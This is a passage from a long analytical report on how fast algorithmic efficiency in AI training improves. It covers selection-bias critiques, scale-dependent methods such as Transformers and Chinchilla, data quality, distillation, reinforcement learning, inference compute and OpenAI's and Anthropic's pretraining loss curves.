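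This test can't detect every form of the problem. For example, the index Scher used contains many tasks for AI agents. Few developers trained models for such tasks in 2023, so older models' scores on them may understate their general ability.

Post-training causes two opposite errors in these estimates. The 3× estimate from data up to 2023 leaves out gains from post-training, so it understates total progress. Many later estimates include those gains but not the compute used to produce them. If half of a new model's training compute went to reinforcement learning and the database lists only the pretraining half, the model looks twice as efficient as it is. Scher believes post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for most of the models in that analysis, though Grok 4 was an exception. The error from omitting post-training compute is likely to be larger for 2026 models,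 because developers now do much more reinforcement learning.

Compute estimates for the leading closed models can also be too high, as Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models showed. If an estimate is four times too high, the calculated b is too low by 0.168 × ln(4), or 0.23 units, which is most of a year's progress. A constant error would not affect year-to-year comparisons, but the errors have probably grown since developers stopped publishing their compute figures, so recent frontier efficiency may be higher than these methods suggest.

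### Whitfill's objection

Parker Whitfill raised a more basic problem with the statistical approach. The model fitted to the 2012–2023 data assumes that in any given year all developers have equally good methods. This is clearly false, and it biases the estimated rate if the quality of a developer's methods is correlated with how much compute it uses. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows this with a simplified scaling law that contains only the data term:

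ln(L) = constant − β × ln(D) − β_year × (years elapsed) − β × ε

Analysts want to estimate the rate of efficiency gain, β_year/β. They can't observe ε, which measures how much better a developer's methods are than the average for that year. If developers with more data also have better methods, analysts will overestimate β and underestimate the rate. They will make the opposite errors if developers with better methods use less data, perhaps because they can win without more.

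The same thing happens with compute in the capability equation, and the effect can be very large. Suppose the true k is 0.168, frontier capability rises 0.55 units a year, and compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Efficiency then improves about 6-fold a year. Analysts estimate k by comparing developers within the same year.

| Methods of a developer with 10 times the compute | Estimated k | Estimated yearly factor |
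|---|---|---|
| 3 times as efficient | 0.248 | 2× |
| Equally efficient | 0.168 | 6× |
| One-third as efficient | 0.088 | about 115× |

Whitfill ran a simulation using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and assuming a true growth rate of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they went with less data (a correlation of −0.5). The exact figures depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

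Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, but the fit to the 2012–2023 data gave about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means the paper overstated the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by a factor of nine. Dividing the rate by nine would turn a gain of 3× a year (a logarithmic rate of 1.10) into a gain of 13% a year (a rate of 0.12). Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, who also led the 2024 paper, concedes in the Epoch AI review that the objection may be "devastating".

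Evidence from individual developers is mixed. Mertens and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic, which have far more compute than most, are about ten times as efficient as small developers, which would make the measured rate too low. Grok 3 and Grok 4 fit the opposite pattern, in which models with more compute have worse methods. In the Rosetta Stone data, the regression on compute and date implies a k of about 0.12, lower than the 0.168 from the Llama families. A lower k is consistent with the Grok pattern holding on average, so the 20× from that regression is probably too high. But random errors in the compute figures would also lower k, and the values for the three families themselves range from 0.12 to 0.20.

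This objection applies less to the sixfold estimate because the models within each Llama family share a training recipe. But the estimate still compares frontier models from different developers. If the lead passes from a developer with average methods to one with excellent methods, b jumps even if neither developer improved its methods that year.

### Whether the rate is constant

Most of these methods produce one yearly rate for the whole period, which may not describe recent years well. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that data up to 2023 showed no sign of efficiency gains speeding up or slowing down. But in the Rosetta Stone data, the growth rate of frontier capability rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024.

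The capability equation gives a rough idea of what this means for efficiency:

yearly factor = exp(yearly capability gain/k) / yearly growth in compute

If k is 0.168 and compute grew 4.5× a year throughout, efficiency improved 1.8× a year before April 2024 and 13× a year after it. Epoch AI's later figure for frontier progress, 14 ECI points a year, implies about 7× a year. These estimates are crude, and part of the later gain came from reasoning models using more inference compute. Still, the historical figure of 3× and Ho's guess of 10× could each be right for its own period.

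Frontier trends also depend on which developer is ahead. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year, but their ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. Each company sped up once, perhaps when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. This supports Whitfill's point that developers have different methods at any given time.

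It is similarly unclear why OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in early 2026, as Cotra and Denain found. Methods may have started to improve faster, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it succeeded, two years of ordinary research and unused compute took effect together. If so, the slow years understate the pace of research and the recent months overstate it, so a forecaster should average over both periods.

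### What range a forecaster can defend

The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment by Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026), reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models using public recipes and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by 3.7. They found the two gains mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9× a year. Whitfill's objection doesn't apply, because Patel and Han chose the compute themselves.

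The experiment left out post-training and the leading developers' unpublished methods, so the true frontier rate is probably higher than 1.9×. The difference in scale makes this less certain, since a run of 10^26 FLOP is ten million times larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations help more at larger scales. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could reproduce less than a 10-fold gain in small experiments, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. But Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models most.

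Algorithmic efficiency at the frontier plausibly improves by 3× to 20× a year, with a central estimate of 6× to 10×. Rates below 3× are hard to reconcile with how fast capability has risen since 2024, unless compute has grown much faster than anyone thinks. Rates above 20× depend on the lowest values of k or on a few unusually inefficient models. For matching a capability level that someone has already reached, 10× to 50× a year is more plausible, with a central estimate of 15× to 20×. Both ranges are judgements rather than statistical intervals, and either could be very wrong, given that Epoch AI's 80% interval is 2× to 50×.

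## Where the efficiency gains come from

Some of the most important new methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, although researchers usually treat the efficiency gain as one number that applies to every run of a given date. The difference affects how well budgets predict capability. A method that halves the compute needed at every scale helps a small developer as much as a rich one, but if the saving grows with the size of the run, the rich developer gains more, and part of the apparent progress in methods comes from spending. Better data and the reuse of other developers' models explain much of the remaining gain, and small developers can often get these cheaply.

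### How more compute can look like better methods

Training methods can be compared on a chart with capability on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal axis, where each step is a tenfold increase. If an old method traces a straight line that rises to the right, a new method that saves the same fraction of compute at every capability level traces a parallel line to its left. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the efficiency gain. A scale-dependent improvement gives a steeper line that starts close to the old one and moves away from it, so the efficiency gain grows with compute.

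Suppose that in 2018 developers adopt a training method that saves more compute the larger the run, and afterwards they change only the size of their runs. The method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 in 2018 and, because runs have grown, by a factor of 100 in 2025. An analyst who compares each year's best model with the old method will report a further tenfold efficiency gain over those seven years, or 39% a year, even though developers have used the same method since 2018. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses a similar example to argue that the eight-month halving of compute requirements in the data up to 2023 is mostly an artefact.

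Most estimates of the yearly rate assume parallel lines. Ho and colleagues assume for their sixfold figure that better methods raise the line's height, b, and leave its slope, k, unchanged. They acknowledge that progress may also have raised k, but leave the question for future work because answering it requires frontier models trained at very different scales.

### Old and new networks at different sizes

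The most direct evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to account for the estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. They worked mainly with the Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They first ran ablations, experiments in which researchers replace one modern component with its older version and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a newer way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.4, and a better activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) reduced it by a factor of 1.2. Newer learning-rate schedules reduced it by less than 5%.

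These savings also overlap, so reverting one component at a time exaggerates what each contributes. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together, they measured a 1.3× loss of efficiency, while the results from reverting each separately implied 3.4×. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T.

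They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the networks behind the best language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. To reach the same loss, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A revised version of the paper gives 7.9 and 29.

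The gap grows because the two losses fall at different rates. In the revised version, the reducible loss falls as C^−0.067 for LSTMs and as C^−0.093 for Transformers. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer needs an amount proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. So

efficiency gain ∝ C / C^0.72 = C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs. If frontier compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the trend Gundlach and colleagues use, the measured gain rises by about 50% a year even without new ideas.

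The other scale-dependent change they identify is the switch to the Chinchilla split between model size and data. They calculate that the older rule was about as good at 10^20 FLOP but needed nearly 10 times as much compute by 2 × 10^23. The first version of the paper treats that larger scale as the 2025 frontier and extrapolates a total gain of 21,400× over LSTMs. The move to Transformers contributes 846×, the Chinchilla split nearly 10×, and everything else about 2.5×. On a log scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of the total.

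A developer that never increased its compute would have gained far less efficiency. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, puts the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 155× for training runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP. At that rate, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the gain would have come from the one-time move to Transformers.

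### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

These experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP for Transformers and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, so the figures for 10^23 extrapolate over at least five orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. Over that range, small errors in the exponents have large effects. Going from 10^17 to 10^23 FLOP multiplies the Transformer's advantage by 48 if the LSTM exponent is 0.067, but only by 15 if it is 0.075. The revised version of the paper lowers the estimated total gain up to 2023 from 6,930× to 3,360×, with an extrapolation range of 485× to 35,860×.

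The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large Transformers, but hardly anyone has done so for large LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap or change its slope. Another of their assumptions probably leads them to understate how much the gains depend on scale. They count mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, as a constant 2× gain. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with compute.

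Large runs fairly clearly gained more from these changes, but nobody knows how much more. The effect is also mostly historical, since every leading developer already uses Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of a modern mixture-of-experts model, measured against an LSTM, grows 63% a year as runs get bigger. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the same model's advantage stays at twofold and doesn't grow. The 63% figure is therefore a poor basis for forecasting next year's models, because it measures efficiency relative to a network that leading developers no longer use.

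The move to Transformers permanently raised the value of compute. With the revised exponents, ten times the compute removes 14% of the reducible loss for an LSTM and 19% for a Transformer. (The Chinchilla formula gives about 30%, but Hoffmann and colleagues used different data and split text into tokens differently.) So when a rich developer and a poor one both switched to Transformers, the rich one's lead grew.

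### Data and models

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a large share of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data, though this is his judgement from experience rather than a measurement.

In an experiment by Patel and Han, better data reduced the compute needed by 12.0× and better model recipes by 3.7×. They trained models with combinations of recipes and data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025. They couldn't compare losses between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. The sum of separate data and recipe effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a developer can get most of the benefit of a better data set without the recipe from the same year.

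The data sets changed greatly over those years. OpenWebText, from 2019, had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model.

Another case has a similar rough breakdown. Nanochat, a small public model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 8× from better data, 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from better use of the chips. These factors are guesses that multiply to the known total, so they are only weak evidence.

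Patel and Han doubt that the 12.0× gain holds for large models. A small model has little capacity, so learning from poor pages leaves less room for better material, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text. If a filter keeps 2 trillion tokens out of 20 trillion, a 1-trillion-token run doesn't have to repeat any, but a 20-trillion-token run has to go through the filtered text ten times, which works less well than training once on the unfiltered text.

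Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied training with plentiful compute and scarce data. Removing the filter made models worse when compute was low, but large models caught up when trained sufficiently, and with enough compute, training without a filter worked best. If this holds at the frontier, the gain from filtering shrinks with scale, whereas the gain from Transformers grew.

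The gain from better data probably doesn't shrink very fast as training compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of data sets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, up to a thousand times the compute of Patel and Han's biggest runs. The researchers who ran it claimed a 10× gain for their best data set, though most of the common web data sets were within 3× of one another.

The 3.7× figure for models may also be too low for large runs. Patel and Han think the main value of the newer recipes was to make large runs possible, because the older recipes would have become unstable or run out of memory at that scale. An experiment with small models can't measure this, because the older recipes still work at that size.

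### Distillation and synthetic data

A developer can also reuse compute that somebody else has paid for, by distilling a larger "teacher" model into a smaller "student". Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. The 3% doesn't include the teacher's training, so distillation saves compute for a developer that gets the teacher's output cheaply, but not for the field as a whole, which had to train both models.

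Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports how well the abilities of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 transferred to student models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The results cover AIME and MATH, which test competition mathematics, and GPQA, which consists of very hard science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
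| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student does well on MATH but scores less than half as high as its teacher on GPQA and AIME. Distillation also saved far more compute on MATH (more than a hundredfold) than on GPQA (several-fold). Epoch AI guesses that, over a broad range of abilities, it saves a developer several-fold in compute but probably not tenfold.

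Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Epoch AI thinks these could amount to 100 billion tokens.

Even a developer that only wants to catch up has to wait until the teacher model is available, and leading developers can keep their strongest models private. Followers probably also still need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to make a model reason well in many different settings.

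Distillation probably has its strongest effect well below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute used to train the smallest model scoring 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. They attribute only 7.5× to progress shared by the whole field. Much of the rest may come from small models trained with the help of larger ones, whose compute is not included in the data.

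### Gains at a fixed scale

Critics object that Gundlach and colleagues tested only a handful of changes, all from 2021 or earlier, and that developers have adopted dozens more since. DeepSeek-V3, for example, splits its parameters into 256 small "experts" plus one that it always uses, and activates only eight of the 256 for each token. Muon, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters during training, roughly halves the compute needed. Gundlach and colleagues note that Muon barely changes the scaling exponent, so small developers should gain about as much from it as large ones.

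There is also evidence of larger gains without more compute. Volunteers competing to train the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) as quickly as possible have made its training roughly ten times more efficient. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of public models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute, although DeepMind described no obvious trick that would explain it.

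The Gopher case may be about data, since DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books as the makers of the public models. The GPT-2 contest is better evidence, but part of its tenfold gain could depend on scale, because some of the same changes did much less in a model with 3.6 million parameters. A long list of innovations is also weaker evidence than it seems, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from separate innovations don't multiply. After objections like these, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raised its estimate of the gain from all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, but only to something under 10×, or about 30% a year.

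Capability has risen quickly without bigger training runs, which is the strongest reason to think that recent gains don't depend on them. Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more plausible explanation than scale-dependent methods. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP supports the same conclusion. A scale-dependent method already in use brings no further gains while runs stay the same size, so developers must have found something new. These new improvements could still work better in large runs than in small ones. Forethought thinks this is likely for reinforcement learning, because a model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reward its successes, but has no conclusive evidence.

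### How much compute a discovery takes

Many improvements have taken little compute to develop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute went into developing each. Half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or on a machine with eight H100s. Training GPT-2 took roughly 10^21 FLOP, which would cost a few thousand dollars at October 2026 rental prices. The larger of the original Transformer models took even less, about 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

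Barnett's count gives a minor adjustment and a new architecture equal weight, so the half of the innovations that took few resources may account for much less than half of the gains. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the computation required doubled each year. If chips deliver 30% to 40% more computation per dollar each year, the cost of such an innovation rises about 50% a year. The leading developers' spending has grown faster than that, but most university budgets have not.

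Even a simple idea can take a lot of compute to recognise as useful. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to establish the Chinchilla correction, which made almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 method that reduces the memory a Transformer needs. It seemed to offer little in the small models on which researchers first tested it, but became important once models grew large enough to run short of memory. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

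Josephson concludes that access to large-scale compute is a significant advantage in research. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can afford many runs at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Running a hundred H100s for a month would cost about $200,000 and perform about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is close to the scale that Gundlach and colleagues could reach only by extrapolation. Both points are probably right. Researchers can find most improvements without frontier-sized runs, but they need far more compute than an academic group usually has.

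Data is easier to test with little compute. *DataDecide* (2025) found that comparing two data sets on small models identifies the better one for a larger model about 80% of the time, and it repeated even its largest runs three times to separate real differences from chance. Mohri's result suggests that such tests may be unreliable for much larger runs, since a filter that wins at small scale may lose at large scale.

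### What a large budget buys

A large budget lets a developer benefit fully from scale-dependent methods and test new ones at a realistic size. It also pays for staff and data. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the leading developers spend billions of dollars on data and on tasks for reinforcement learning. Rivals can't easily copy a private data set, but they can capture some of its value by training on the output of a model that was trained on it.

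Published architectures, training rules with a flat gain and public data sets spread almost freely. They help a small developer catch up with last year's frontier, but they don't close the gap with this year's, because large developers use them too. Ideas also flow in both directions, since OpenAI and DeepSeek can read each other's papers. Distillation is the main exception because it helps followers much more than leaders. Epoch AI guesses that it closes part, but not all, of a tenfold gap in compute.

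The gap between open and closed models is roughly what this would predict. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points, or four months, since January 2026. At a k of 0.168, 8 points correspond to about a sevenfold difference in effective compute, and the k values for individual Llama families give a range of 5-fold to 16-fold. Many open-weight developers have about a tenth of the leaders' compute, or less. Anthropic, for instance, spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Followers therefore seem to get most new methods within months but stay behind by about as much as their compute would predict, or somewhat more if they have tuned their models to the benchmarks.

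## Capability gained after pretraining

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 is far more capable. The difference comes from reinforcement learning and from having the model reason at length before it answers. Neither adds to the cost of pretraining, so an analyst who knew only the pretraining budgets would have expected the two models to be about equally capable.

### Reinforcement learning

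Pretraining teaches a model to continue text as its author would have, even when the author was wrong. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to succeed at tasks. After many thousands of mathematics problems, for example, it checks its results and abandons failed approaches more often. In Raschka's account, pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. The harness, the software that connects the model to tools and runs it over many steps, then lets the model apply that knowledge.

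In its R1-Zero experiment, DeepSeek added only reinforcement learning to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3, and the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek reports that this took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of the 2.788 million it had used for DeepSeek-V3. The gains are probably smaller on work that is harder to grade than mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

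Pretraining still matters for reinforcement learning, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task to learn from it. Suppose a developer has a model attempt each task 16 times. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of the tasks produce any success to learn from. If a better pretrained model succeeds once in 20 attempts, 56% of the tasks do. So a larger pretraining budget can raise capability both directly and by helping the model learn more from reinforcement learning.

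Reinforcement learning was a bargain at first because developers had used so little of it. OpenAI said that it used an order of magnitude more training compute of this kind for o3 than for o1. The effect of such an increase on total training compute depends on the starting point. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and the developer repeatedly increases reinforcement learning tenfold:

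| Reinforcement learning | Pretraining | Total | Rise in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | |
| 10 | 100 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 450% |

If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold three times, the first increase raises total training compute by only about 9%, so capability can jump with little change in the total. The third makes the total 5.5 times as large. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, further gains from scaling it up require much more total compute. Total training compute should then become a better guide to capability again, though the pretraining budget alone would be a worse guide than before.

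### Inference compute

A developer or customer can also leave the model unchanged and use more computation for each answer. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or it can generate many attempts, from which a vote or a checking program selects one.

In OpenAI's tests on the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. That gain reflects both reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The score for o1 rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when a scoring program picked from 1,000 attempts. The model itself stayed the same, so these further gains came from inference compute and the way of choosing an answer. The returns diminished sharply, since 64 times the computation added only 9 points.

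Repeated attempts help most when a computer can recognise a correct answer, as it can with a formal proof or a program that has to pass tests. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves each task in 20% of attempts would solve 89% of tasks within ten attempts if the attempts were independent. Real attempts tend to share the same mistakes, so the true gain is smaller. Without a reliable way to check answers, the developer has to choose among them with something like a vote, which fails whenever the most common answer is wrong.

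A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 10^14 FLOP to write a 500-token answer and 10^16 FLOP to write 50,000 tokens of reasoning, assuming 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. At 10% utilisation and October 2026 prices for the H100, the longer output costs about eight cents. Ten billion such outputs would use as much compute as a 10^26 FLOP training run. One user can therefore buy a large improvement for a few cents, but a developer that provides it to all its customers may need far more chips for serving than for training.

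Inference compute weakens the link between capability and training compute, including the training compute used for reinforcement learning. A capability score describes a model at a particular setting. The table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking and o3 at its "high" setting. Both models would probably score lower if they had to answer immediately, although their training compute would be the same.

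### Models with equal loss and unequal capability

In December 2026 Kaplan published pairs of figures that show how much capability can change while pretraining loss stays the same. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them. The public ECI scores in the table below come from Epoch AI. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024.

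| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

The AECI is Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to public notes on Epoch AI, Anthropic copied Epoch AI's implementation and added its own benchmarks. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic's internal results overlap little with the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

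The choice of index makes little difference for these seven models, since the two scores never differ by much more than 2 points. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the AECI takes most of its models from Epoch AI's data.

OpenAI probably built GPT-4o, o1 and o3 on the same pretrained model or on very similar ones. The loss fell by only 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3, but the AECI score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in the older way, with a larger pretraining run. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its AECI score was 10 points higher, so lower loss did bring more capability. However, GPT-4.5 still scored 12 points below o3.

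These losses use natural logarithms, so a loss of 0.904 means that the model gave the true next token a probability of about 40.5% on (geometric) average, and a loss of 0.876 means about 41.6%. Differences as small as this 0.028 can still matter a great deal. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains the GPT-4.5 team's view that predicting text slightly better requires a better internal model of the world, which can change behaviour disproportionately.

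The capability equation from Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the pretraining compute needed to get the same results. On their scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and o3 scores 2.51. With k at 0.168, the step from GPT-4o to o3 corresponds to exp(0.74/0.168), or about 80 times the compute, and the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 corresponds to about 7 times. The o3 figure could be anywhere from 40 to nearly 500, depending on which Llama family's k is used, but even 40 times the compute would have been a much more expensive way to improve on GPT-4o.

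These comparisons may overstate how much post-training improves models in general, because developers use reinforcement learning to train models on the same kinds of computer-graded tasks that the indices include.

It is also unclear how much of the faster progress since 2024 came from reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that the April 2024 break in the ECI and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024 both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. But OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of the faster time-horizon trend to February or March 2024 and notes that several models on that trend lack reasoning. It still tentatively attributes the change to reasoning because the alternatives seem less likely. Ordinary post-training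 may also have contributed. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which had no reasoning mode, scored 3 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at nearly the same loss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a reasoning mode, scored another 7 points higher.

### The loss curves

Developers are still working on pretraining. In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, excluding OpenAI's newest internal model, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

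The direction of the change is clearer than its size. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the recent fall is four to ten times as fast as the earlier one, depending on how METR fits the trend. The later slope is also based on less than a year of releases.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have started falling faster, but the change is less clear. Figures published by 机器之心 imply that it fell by about 0.025 a year from February 2025 to April 2026 and by 0.043 a year from then until November, or 1.7 times as fast. METR suggests that the contrast with OpenAI is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

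Kaplan says that only the slopes can be compared, not the levels, because each company tests on its own code. Comparing the slopes still needs some care, because Anthropic's loss had much less room to fall. It was 0.250 in April 2026, while OpenAI's was probably near 0.88 when its fast decline began. In proportion to those levels, the recent declines are almost the same, at 17% and 18% a year. This could be a coincidence, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of either loss is irreducible.

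### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

The simplest explanation for the break in the curve is that OpenAI was catching up after a two-year pretraining stall. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026 that appeared close to the break, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2's pretraining. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up again.

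This explanation combines larger runs with accumulated research, and the published curve can't show how much each contributed. If most of the fall came from larger runs, it will continue only as long as OpenAI can keep enlarging them, whereas if most of it came from a backlog of research, the pace should drop once OpenAI has used up that backlog.

AI systems may also have accelerated the research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can't easily check METR's analysis, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

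nostalgebraist, who suspects that reinforcement learning explains Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025, points out that nobody credited AI assistance with OpenAI's similar acceleration in 2024, because the agents of the time were too weak. That argument concerns capability scores, and reinforcement learning could not have caused a fall in pretraining loss. But even if AI assistance doubled the pace of research at OpenAI as well, a doubling is too small to account for a sevenfold change without other causes.

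The break could also be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern and that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small, but he doubts that an artefact explains the shape of the curve. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the comparison between those two models is unreliable. However, the change came about two years too early to have caused the break.

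The choice of test text is a more serious concern. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on more code, they would get better at predicting OpenAI's code without improving as much on everything else. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the loss on several kinds of text. Catch-up is still the most likely explanation because it fits both Brockman's description and the timing, but more than one of these causes probably contributed.

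### Why the capability indices show no matching break

Capability apparently did not suddenly begin to improve much faster in early 2026, though it might have been expected to if pretraining did. METR compared OpenAI's loss with the ECI and with its own METR Capability Index (MCI), and neither index has a break at that time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the MCI.

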